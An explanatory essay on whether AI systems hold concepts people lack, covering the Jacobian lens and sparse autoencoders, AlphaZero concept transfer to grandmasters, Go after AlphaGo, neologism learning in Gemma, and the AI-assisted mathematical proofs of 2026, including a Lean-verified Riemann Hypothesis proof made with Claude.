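Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the activations h at a middle layer. The researchers calculate how a slight change in h would change the last layer's activations, for the current word and later ones, and average the results over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, J. The model already has a table, W, that turns its last activations into a score for each word in its vocabulary. Apart from a rescaling step, the scores WJh rank words by how strongly h tends to make the model produce them. Averaging over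 many texts picks out the words the model could produce in general, rather than those it is about to produce. Each word gets its own direction in the space of activations, and the researchers define the "J-space" as everything one can make by adding together a small number of these directions. *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model.

When Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Similar swaps redirected the answer in 70% of trials on a set of 50 two-step questions.

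The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but it has a large effect on what the model can report. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They split the representation of each possible answer into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part had only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it for another item's put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside part.

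The experiments suggest that the other 90% holds ordinary information rather than thoughts that have no human equivalent. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The information that the text was Spanish must also have been somewhere outside the J-space, in a form that the model could use but not report. Likewise, the model could break lines at the right width without any number appearing in the lens, although numbers appeared when someone asked how long a line was.

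So the same familiar information can be inside the J-space for one purpose and outside it for another. Gurnee and colleagues found that the features outside it mostly handled low-level grammar and bookkeeping. Variance is also a poor guide to the number of concepts, just as a loud hum can make up most of the energy in a recording of a conversation without adding to what the speakers say.

These results don't rule out machine concepts that people lack, because the lens can find only what corresponds to single words or pieces of words in the model's vocabulary. It already works less well on human concepts that take several words to express. A concept that nobody has a word for would have no direction of its own, and would appear as several loosely related words or not at all.

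### Why an unlabelled feature need not be alien

Researchers also look for features without starting from words. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. A person or another model then tries to label each direction. Some directions are hard to label, so one might suspect that they are concepts people don't have.

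A small example shows why this view may be wrong. Let x be 1 for French texts and 0 for English ones, and y be 1 for contracts and 0 for recipes. Suppose researchers find the directions u = x + y and v = x − y instead of x and y.

| Text | x | y | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French contract | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| French recipe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| English contract | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| English recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

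Together, u and v contain only language and type of document, because x = (u + v)/2 and y = (u − v)/2. Yet each looks alien on its own. French recipes and English contracts get the same score on u, and someone who looked only at u would struggle to say what they have in common. Similarly, French contracts and English recipes get the same score on v.

A direction can also lack a label because it marks something uninteresting, such as the position of a word in a line, because the dictionary has split one concept into pieces, or because no one has looked hard enough. To make a serious case for a new concept, researchers would have to show that the direction sorts new cases usefully, that changing it changes the network's output in the expected way, and that no simple combination of known concepts does the same job. Even then, people might be able to learn the concept quickly.

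### Systems trained on problems that nobody has solved

In reinforcement learning, a system gets a reward when it succeeds, for instance when the proof checker Lean accepts its proof, and it doesn't have to imitate anyone. If a problem is unsolved because people lack a concept, the system can't have learned that concept from human text. AlphaZero suggests that a system might still find the concept without human examples, but AlphaZero played games that people had studied for centuries.

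Wentworth's hypothesis concerns physical systems, and it isn't obvious what "far away" means in mathematics. Perhaps the closest equivalent is the rest of a proof, which uses the statement of a lemma but not the lemma's own proof. If a statement is useful in many proofs, the hypothesis suggests that separately trained systems will tend to find it, and that people who worked on the same problems for long enough would too. But the statement may still be too long for a person to use.

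Huh and colleagues' argument gives less reason to expect convergence here, because they apply it only to systems that have to do well on many tasks. They say a system with a single purpose might find shortcuts, or even effective representations "detached from reality". A network rewarded only for solving one family of equations could therefore learn something that works only for those equations. A language model that gets reinforcement training after learning from human text is a mixed case. It starts with human concepts, and the rewards may lead it to recombine them or add others.

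Researchers could test these predictions by training two systems with different designs on the same unsolved problems, without letting either learn from the other. They could then check whether both have a direction that sorts new cases in the same way. If many such pairs solved the problems but shared no such direction, that would count against convergence. If they did share one, researchers would still need to teach it to people and see whether they could use it. Machines might converge on a concept that people never manage to learn. Wentworth would then be right that different learners converge, but wrong that they converge on the concepts people use.

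## Can people be taught what only a machine knew?

Two machines might share a concept that people lack, but only trying to teach it would show whether people can learn it. In a transfer test, researchers show people examples of a machine's concept, then check whether they do better on new cases. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether four leading chess grandmasters could learn concepts from AlphaZero. They published a revised version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

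### Finding a concept without a name for it

Earlier work on AlphaZero looked for concepts from a human list. Schut's team started from AlphaZero's own choices. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. The researchers assumed that some concept explains this preference, and that the concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations. They therefore looked for a v that satisfies

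v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t,

where z⁺ₜ stands for the activations t moves into the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for those t moves into a rejected one. If the preferred line is good because it avoids something, the inequality goes the other way.

Many vectors pass this test, so they took the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which usually makes most of the entries zero. Suppose a network has only two activations. At two successive steps, they are (3, 1) and (4, 1) in the preferred line and (1, 1) and (2, 3) in the rejected one, so the differences are (2, 0) and (2, −2). If v must separate the lines by at least 1 at each step, a margin that rules out v = (0, 0), the smallest solution is v = (½, 0). The candidate concept is then whatever the first activation responds to. Finding the smallest v is a convex optimisation problem, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that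 is only the best in its neighbourhood.

The researchers looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned late by using positions in which two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. They also checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled, including a standard set of strategic themes, for which the inequalities held in 92% of new cases.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

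Many of the candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To remove these, Schut and colleagues first checked whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

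The second filter compared AlphaZero's games with human ones. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from each through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions in the activations. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games gave 8,269 directions and human games 7,857. They then rebuilt each candidate vector twice, once from each set of directions, using the same number of directions both times. For example, if the human directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the closest they can get to (1, 2, 2) is (1, 2, 0), with a squared error of 4. If AlphaZero's are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the closest is (0, 2, 2), with a squared error of 1. The novelty score is the human error minus AlphaZero's, which is 3. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's directions gave a smaller error however many directions were used.

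The second filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 would have survived both filters. Players may still know a concept that passes the second filter but avoid the positions in which it matters, perhaps because those positions are risky.

### Lessons for four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those positions and tried new ones that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which positions belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores do not identify the players.

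| Grandmaster | Correct before the lessons | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%.

In one position, the grandmaster, playing White, used the ninth move to put a bishop on e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's pawn is now on h6. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. This trade leaves White better off because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, even though players usually value a queen at 9 points and the other two pieces at 6 together. If the pawn were not on h6, White would be losing after the same trade.

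After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever as it provokes h6". In a second position illustrating the same concept, AlphaZero planned to advance a pawn in front of its own king, which the grandmaster described as "not natural". The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in none of the four positions before the lesson and in two of four new ones afterwards.

It is hard to say what the player learned. The researchers describe the concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's and exploiting weaknesses. They say chess players already knew each element, but the combination was new, and that it may not be clear what the examples have in common.

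The lessons did not always work. For another concept, which involved gaining space while behind in material, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an example before the lesson but rejected its move in a new example afterwards. Schut's team concluded that this player had probably not learned the concept and might have needed more examples.

### How much the chess study shows

The study had no human control group. The researchers compared student networks that had learned different things, but they describe no players who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions or took both tests without a lesson. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* acknowledges that the lessons may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, though it argues that top players do this anyway. Testing each player on a concept they had not been taught, as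 well as the one they had, would have helped to settle this.

The statistics are also weaker than they look. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But with eight rises, three ties and two falls adding up to 11 puzzles, the standard error across 13 independent concepts must be at least 0.32. The gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero, which is still unlikely to be chance.

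The study also could not count the concepts that people are unable to learn, because the teachability filter had already discarded everything that a student network failed to learn. The 97.6% is not an estimate of their number, since it includes familiar ideas and useless ones. A network's success is a poor guide to a person's, because the student had the same design as its teacher and could train on the same positions repeatedly.

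Finally, solving a few similar positions is weak evidence of having a concept. A grandmaster who had merely become more willing to sacrifice material might also have scored better on the second test. The results make it plausible that excellent players can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas from a few examples, but they provide very little evidence about concepts that people could learn only with great effort or not at all.

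### Go after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers many more players. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind system, beat the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game became famous because almost no human would have played it. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Strong Go programs became publicly available in 2017.

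Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They compared the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move a strong program would have made. If the program estimates a 52% chance after its own move and 49% after the player's, the player has lost three percentage points. They also looked for moves that no one had played before in the same situation. According to Scientific American, they searched the first 60 moves of each game, and a game whose first novel move came at move 9 scored higher for novelty than one whose first came at move 15.

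Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after AI overtook them. Novel moves became more common and became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues say only that the programs "may have prompted" players to abandon traditional strategies, since other things changed over the same years. A natural experiment described in *Computers and chess masters* makes the causal claim more convincing. Players with access to the new software improved significantly, but those serving in the Korean army, who had no access, did not.

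These measures can't distinguish understanding from memory. A professional who memorises a program's opening will make better moves, and the first person to copy one of its new moves in a game will get credit for novelty. Some of the improvement could therefore come from people who know what to play but not why.

Changes later in the game are harder to explain by memory, because positions soon differ from anything a player has studied. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another. They treated groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network. Two points have a strong link if adding a stone at random tends to change who will probably control both. Their measure, tension, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths. Tension equals w for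 two groups joined by a link of strength w, and 2w for three groups that all have links of strength w with one another. So tension rises when a player has to consider many parts of the board at once.

Tension in professional games was higher after 2016 than before, but it had been rising since about 2008. Programs were much weaker than professionals then, so AlphaGo can't have started the trend. Cerioli and colleagues also found that human errors became more frequent as fights accumulated, while the error rate of a mixed group of AI programs seemed to stay low. Professionals may have learned to enter positions that they still can't handle as well as a program can.

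People have certainly not learned to do everything that Go programs do. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, a rating of 5,185 and reports that no person has exceeded 3,900. By the usual formula, a player rated 3,900 would be expected to win about one game in 1,600 against it. But the program also examines far more positions than a person can, so this gap isn't evidence of closed concepts.

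### Passing a machine's strategy from person to person

A concept becomes part of human knowledge only if people can pass it on once the machine is no longer available. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested this by giving 1,155 people a puzzle. Players made ten moves through a network of positions, gaining or losing points with each move. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn 200 points per move, or 2,000 in total. A player who first accepted three losses of 50 could reach a part of the network where each of the remaining seven moves earned 400, for a total of 2,650. A small neural network learned the second strategy after about five minutes of training.

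The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three players in the first generation were machines. Later players saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and watched and copied that player's moves. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. Every network was new to them, so they couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised route.

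In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations that began with machines, 90% of the first learners chose a machine to copy. In nine of these 15 populations, at least one person used the strategy in every later generation, although only the first learners could have watched a machine. The other six lost it. Between 30% and 50% of the people in the machine populations also described the strategy in writing, so they had done more than imitate it.

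This study is better evidence of learning than the chess study, because it had a control group and the learners could state the rule they had learned. But the rule is to accept a loss now for a larger gain later, which anyone who has saved money already understands, so the machines gave people a new use for a concept they already had.

The pilot experiments give more direct evidence of how much time and effort learning takes. Brinkmann and colleagues found that people who spent a quarter of an hour on the task could neither learn nor pass on strategies that required long and precise sequences of actions. Nobody tested whether a week of practice or a written list would have been enough.

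### New words for a machine's concepts

In these experiments people learned mainly from examples, and explanations might work better. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that models can now justify their actions in English. But a justification in ordinary words may not fit the concept behind the action. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) assumes that people and machines have different concepts, and argues that people should therefore invent words for the machine's concepts as well as for their own. A good word would be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise.

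In a follow-up, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught new words to a small language model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. A language model represents every word by a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word, left the rest of the model unchanged, and adjusted only the numbers for that word. The training examples ended with a request for an answer of the kind the new word named, followed by an answer with the intended property, such as being one sentence long. They measured success by

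(score with the new word − normal score) / (score of the training examples − normal score),

which is 0 if the word has no effect and 1 if it works as well as the examples. Over seven properties, the average was 92%.

The researchers then asked the model what its new words meant. They tested each answer by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether it had the same effect. One synonym the model gave for the word that produced one-sentence answers was "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms". Other examples were weaker. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer produced some flattery, and asking for a "tiny" one produced some wrong answers.

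These results are strange because the model uses familiar words in unfamiliar ways, like false friends in a foreign language. It uses "lack" to mean brevity, a concept people already have, and a person can learn this usage from one sentence.

The experiments show that a description can change a model's behavior without explaining anything to a person. One new word made Gemma give incorrect answers. A longer description, based on the model's replies to a questionnaire, scored 127%, a stronger effect than that of the training examples. Yet its advice was to use random words, incomplete sentences and a confused tone, and a reader might never guess that the aim was to give wrong answers. Researchers would have to test such descriptions on people to find out whether people can learn from them.

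The closest thing to a machine's own concept in the paper is a new word for answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability. People have no everyday word for this property. With the new word, 67% of Gemma's answers had this property, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt. People can understand the definition without necessarily being able to recognise such answers, and nobody tested whether they can.

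### Learning experiments outside games

Some recent experiments test people's learning outside games, but they teach knowledge that people already had. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a language model put the unspoken knowledge of experienced tutors into words. Novice tutors read different versions of this guidance and then responded to students' mistakes. Researchers could use the same design to test whether people can learn a machine's concept, with a machine in place of the experienced tutors.

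*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms of LearnLM, an AI tutor that worked under human supervision. The trial rightly measured learning by a question on a new topic, the first question of the next unit. After help from LearnLM, 66.2% of students answered it correctly, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone. The estimated difference was 5.5 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so there may have been no benefit.

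Testing people without AI help matters just as much, because if they could consult the machine during a transfer test, researchers could easily mistake its ability for theirs. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews experiments that compare students who had access to AI with students who did not, and test both groups without it. In one experiment with 275 participants, students with AI did better on an exercise but learned no more than the others.

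### A test for costly and closed concepts

To distinguish concepts that are hard for people to learn from those they cannot learn, researchers would have to keep the concepts that the chess study discarded. They could start with directions in the machine's activations that sort new cases correctly and affect its choices, and rank them by how much training a student network needs to learn each one. They would then try to teach people both the easy and the difficult ones. Chess endings with seven or fewer pieces would suit this test because computers have worked out the result of every such position, so researchers could check answers without relying on AlphaZero's evaluation.

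One group would study examples of the chosen concept. A control group would spend as long on examples of the machine's other concepts, so that both groups would equally expect strange moves. A third group would study a rule the researchers invented, with about as many conditions as the machine's concept seems to have. If people learned the invented rule but not the machine's concept, poor teaching in general or the number of conditions would probably not explain the failure.

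The researchers would also vary how much learners study and what help they get, such as a sheet for recording intermediate results. Everyone would take the tests without the machine.

| Result on new cases, compared with the control group | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Better after ten hours | People can learn it with ordinary study |
| Better only after hundreds of hours | It is costly in time |
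| Better only with written aids | It is costly in memory, or people are following a procedure |
| No better under any condition | It is closed, extremely costly or badly taught |

The researchers could test whether people in the third row had acquired a concept by asking them to invent new examples, predict how the answer changes when one piece moves, and teach someone who has never seen the machine's examples. A person who only follows a procedure would probably struggle with the first two.

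The last row needs far more data than the others. Suppose the control group gets 25% of the answers right. Each group would have to give about 70 independent answers for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 47%, a gain as large as the grandmasters'. Detecting a rise to 30% with the same probability would take about 1,250 answers per group, and more in practice, because answers from the same person are not independent. World champions could hardly supply that many, so most of the learners would have to be amateurs, who might fail for reasons that would not stop a grandmaster.

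A large study in which nobody improved would be more convincing if someone had predicted the result. For the single artificial neuron, the rule that determines its output was enough to prove that no training could succeed. If a theory of human learning correctly predicted which of a machine's concepts people would master, its explanation of the failures would be a reason to call the concepts they didn't master closed to humans.

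## Did the machine proofs of 2026 need new concepts?

Nobody has yet given mathematicians a transfer test on a machine's proof. But AI systems produced several major proofs in 2026, and people's attempts to follow them are the best substitute available. For each proof, we can ask which ideas it used, whether any were new, and how long people took to understand it.

### Results from May to October

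In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946, which is to place n points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Erdős used a square grid. If neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart, a point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 1: four in its own row and column, and eight more because 3² + 4² = 5². This gives about 6n pairs. Other spacings do somewhat better as n grows, but Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better: for any fixed ε > 0, every large enough set of n points has fewer than n^(1+ε) such pairs. The model found a counterexample. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this was the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers and other mathematicians wrote an exposition of the proof, so experts could evidently follow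 it.

In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving a problem about these equations, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, by the neuroscientist Zador, the proof shows that if an outside force pushes the fluid, its speed can become infinite in a finite time. On 20 November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result.

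One OpenAI proof shows that an arrangement of points exists, and the other shows that a flow exists. A system might find such an example by trying many constructions, so these proofs are weaker evidence of a new concept than a proof that something holds in every case would be.

In October, OpenAI released 706 results at once, by Understanding AI's count, and later retracted some of them. People also found flaws in some of its Lean proofs, according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*. Lean cannot detect, for example, that the statement being proved differs from the original problem. One manuscript claims to prove a case of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium problem about which features of certain geometric shapes come from polynomial equations. A specialist reportedly doubted that anyone yet understood the proof, but people have had only a couple of months to study it, and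 referees sometimes spend years on a human proof.

### What the Riemann Hypothesis claims

The most important machine proof of the year is the one Alpöge announced on 20 November. He works at Anthropic and found it with the company's model Claude. It proves the Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis is about the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

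This sum is finite only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other points have real part 1/2, and so lie on a vertical line called the critical line. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions a database of more than 103 billion of these points, all on the line.

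The zeta function is connected to primes because ζ(s) is also the product, over all primes p, of 1 + 1/pˢ + 1/p²ˢ + …. Multiplying this out gives the term 1/nˢ exactly once for each positive whole number n. To see what the zeros imply, we can give each power of a prime p the weight log p and every other number the weight 0, then add up the weights as far as x. The total, called a von Mangoldt sum, is close to x, for example 94.0 for x = 100 and about 999,587 for x = 1,000,000.

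Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the difference between this total and x. The wave from a zero with real part β grows like x^β. If the hypothesis is true, the difference grows only slightly faster than √x. A single zero with real part 0.9 would eventually make the difference much larger. For x = 10¹⁰⁰, for example, x^0.9 is 10⁹⁰, while √x is 10⁵⁰.

### Old ideas in an August theorem

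Three months before Alpöge's announcement, Claude contributed to a weaker theorem that people have had more time to study. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery showed that if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, at least two thirds of the zeros are simple (not repeated). *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, which lists Claude as its author, states in its abstract that, even without assuming the hypothesis, at least two thirds are simple and on the critical line. The previous record was 5/12.

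The proof adapts Montgomery's argument using an expression that André Weil had studied. In simplified form, a zero on the line contributes a square, u², to Weil's expression. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair contributes a product, 2uv. But

2uv = ½(u + v)² − ½(u − v)²,

so a pair off the line contributes one positive square and one negative square. James Sylvester proved in the nineteenth century that the numbers of positive and negative squares stay the same however one rewrites such an expression, as long as the squares are independent. Information about the signs therefore limits how many zeros can be off the line.

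All these ingredients were decades old. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, reached a similar result by combining a paper by Bombieri with one by Murty and Zaharescu, and asks whether someone could have combined them 26 years before Claude. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri from September and a slight improvement by Knausgård from October. So people could follow the theorem within weeks and prove it in other ways. They already had every concept it needed but had not combined them.

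### Stepanov's argument

In a note that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge calls his November proof a descendant of a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov's argument proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Weil had proved this version in the 1940s by much more elaborate methods.

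For many curves, the function-field version is a claim about how many solutions an equation has. The equation y² = x³ + x + 1 has four solutions modulo 7: x = 0 with y = 1 or 6, and x = 2 with y = 2 or 5. We would expect an equation of this kind to have about p solutions modulo a prime p, and the hypothesis limits the difference to 2√p. For p = 7 the limit is about 5.3, and the actual difference is 3.

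Let f(x) be the right-hand side. About half of the nonzero remainders are squares, so f(x) should be a nonzero square for about half of the values of x. Let N be the actual number of such values. Stepanov found an upper limit on N by building a polynomial R that vanishes many times at each of these values. For example, (x − 3)² vanishes twice at x = 3, because both it and its derivative, 2(x − 3), are zero there. The number of times a polynomial vanishes at a point is its multiplicity there.

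A polynomial that isn't identically zero has no more zeros than its degree, even if we count repeats. So if R vanishes M times at each of the N values,

N × M ≤ degree of R.

If R had degree 60 and vanished ten times at each value, for instance, there could be at most six of them.

To make R vanish M times at a point, Stepanov needed R and its first M − 1 derivatives to be zero there. Normally each extra condition would require an extra coefficient, which would raise the degree and gain nothing. But modulo p, the derivative of xᵖ is p·xᵖ⁻¹ = 0, so powers of xᵖ can raise the degree of R without complicating its derivatives. Also, xᵖ equals x at every value of x, by Fermat's little theorem. Stepanov could therefore express all the conditions in fewer equations than he had coefficients.

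If f has degree d, a standard version of the argument gives roughly

N ≤ p/2 + 2dM + dp/M.

Suppose p is about a million and d is 3. The last two terms add up to 30,600 with M = 100 and 60,300 with M = 10,000, but only about 8,500 with M = 700. Their sum is smallest when M is √(p/2), which makes the error a constant times √p, as the hypothesis requires.

This gives only an upper bound on N, but the same argument gives an upper bound on the number of x for which f(x) is not a square. The two numbers add up to nearly p, so neither can be far below p/2.

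### Why whole numbers are harder

Stepanov's argument depends on derivatives, and whole numbers have no useful derivative. Suppose an operation D on whole numbers obeyed the usual rules for sums and products, D(a + b) = D(a) + D(b) and D(ab) = aD(b) + bD(a). Then D(1) = D(1 × 1) = 2D(1), so D(1) = 0. Every positive whole number is a sum of 1s, so D would be 0 for all of them.

Divisibility is the nearest substitute for vanishing. If a nonzero whole number A is divisible by p^M for every prime p in some set, A must be at least as large as the product of all these powers. Taking logarithms gives

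M × (sum of log p over the set) ≤ log |A|.

This has the same form as Stepanov's inequality, except that the size of a number has replaced the degree of a polynomial. The left side also contains the weights from the von Mangoldt sum.

Number theorists have long used arguments of this kind with M = 1. For example, the number of ways to choose 10 things from 20 is 20 × 19 × … × 11 divided by 10 × 9 × … × 1, which is 184,756. The primes 11, 13, 17 and 19 appear in the first product and nothing in the second can cancel them, so their product, 46,189, divides 184,756. In general, the product of the primes between n and 2n divides the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. That number is less than 4ⁿ, so the logarithms of these primes add up to less than n log 4, or about 1.39n.

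The correct total is close to n. For n = 1,000,000, this argument therefore overestimates it by up to about 386,000, while proving the Riemann Hypothesis would require an error closer to 1,000. That accuracy would require an object that is divisible by high powers of many primes at once but is barely larger than that divisibility requires, and a way to bound its size without already knowing how many primes there are.

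The number theorist Michael Rubinstein has explained the main argument of Alpöge's proof in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, this tension between high divisibility and limited size is one of the proof's central ideas. The proof gets its objects from theta functions and from elliptic curves with complex multiplication. These curves have an extra symmetry. For example, y² = x³ − x still holds if we replace (x, y) by (−x, iy). Doing this twice changes only the sign of y, just as multiplying a number by i twice changes its sign.

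Such curves are exceptionally regular at certain primes. If we allow i as a number, 5 is no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), but 3, 7 and 11 still are. Number theorists call primes that stay prime in this way inert. Modulo each inert prime p, the curve y² = x³ − x has exactly p solutions, the number one would expect. For example, it has seven solutions modulo 7.

### A chain of theta lifts

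The simplest theta function is

θ(t) = 1 + 2(e^(−πt) + e^(−4πt) + e^(−9πt) + …),

in which the exponents contain the squares 1, 4, 9 and so on. It has a hidden symmetry: θ(1/t) is always √t times θ(t). For example, θ(4) is about 1.000007 and θ(1/4) is about 2.000014, exactly twice as much. Riemann used this symmetry in his 1859 paper.

Number theorists also use theta functions of two variables, Θ(x, y), which have symmetries in each. If f(x) is a function with suitable symmetries, they can form

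g(y) = ∫ f(x) Θ(x, y) dx.

The new function g gets symmetries in y from Θ. Number theorists call g a theta lift of f, and they call highly symmetric functions like f and g automorphic forms. Since g is an automorphic form, they can lift it again with another theta function, forming a chain of lifts.

Alpöge describes each lift as imitating one more unit of multiplicity. The proof uses a chain of about √X lifts for primes up to X, or about a million when X = 10¹². Number theorists usually lift a function once or a fixed number of times. Alpöge expected the length of this chain to make his colleagues "fall out of their chairs", and he credits it to Claude.

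A square root is less surprising if one knows Stepanov's argument, in which the best M is also about the square root of p. Alpöge asked what else the length could be. But the comparison explains only why √X was a natural length to try, not why a lift can take the place of multiplicity or why the method still works after a million lifts.

The idea came partly from Alpöge, who says he planned to combine two ideas, one of them already new, that he had seen work together in a simpler setting, and guided the work to the right analogy. Geekweek's *Wyścig o milion dolarów z AI. Matematycy wątpią w sens dalszej pracy* (2026) reports that the proof builds on a result OpenAI had released in October, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This is the weaker claim that the real parts of the zeros are all below some fixed number less than 1.

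Number theorists already knew theta functions, elliptic curves and Stepanov's argument. The best candidate for a new concept in the proof is the use of a growing chain of lifts in place of multiplicity. It groups many constructions together and suggests what to do with them, as a concept should.

### Checking and shortening the proof

Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge then published a four-page note and the complete argument in Lean, but no ordinary paper. The code had 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

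On 21 November, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library, and the organisation that develops Lean certified both the statement and the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also compiled every file and confirmed that the theorem was Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. One of the checkers he used took just over three minutes.

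The experts were sure the proof was correct before any of them could explain it. The number theorist Alex Kontorovich described this situation in Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*. Normally he would read a paper line by line and finish with a deep understanding of why the theorem is true. Here the computer had accepted the proof, but he did "not yet" understand it.

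On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions, also made with Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5 per cent of the original's length.

ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* gives two reasons for the original's length. First, the final argument took up only 6.6% of the code, and the rest built the tools for it, including much established mathematics that Mathlib did not yet contain. Second, the argument was roundabout. Volunteers who tried to remove everything the final theorems did not use could cut only about 8% of the code, and what was left did not compile. Sernau got much further by replacing definitions with what they stood for, simplifying the resulting long argument, and then packing it into definitions again. Some parts needed completely different arguments.

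The 17 million lines did not measure how difficult the ideas were, since more than 99% of them could be removed in five days. But the shorter versions may still be hard to follow. Claude wrote all of their code and documentation, and no mathematician had read either of them in full when Sernau released them.

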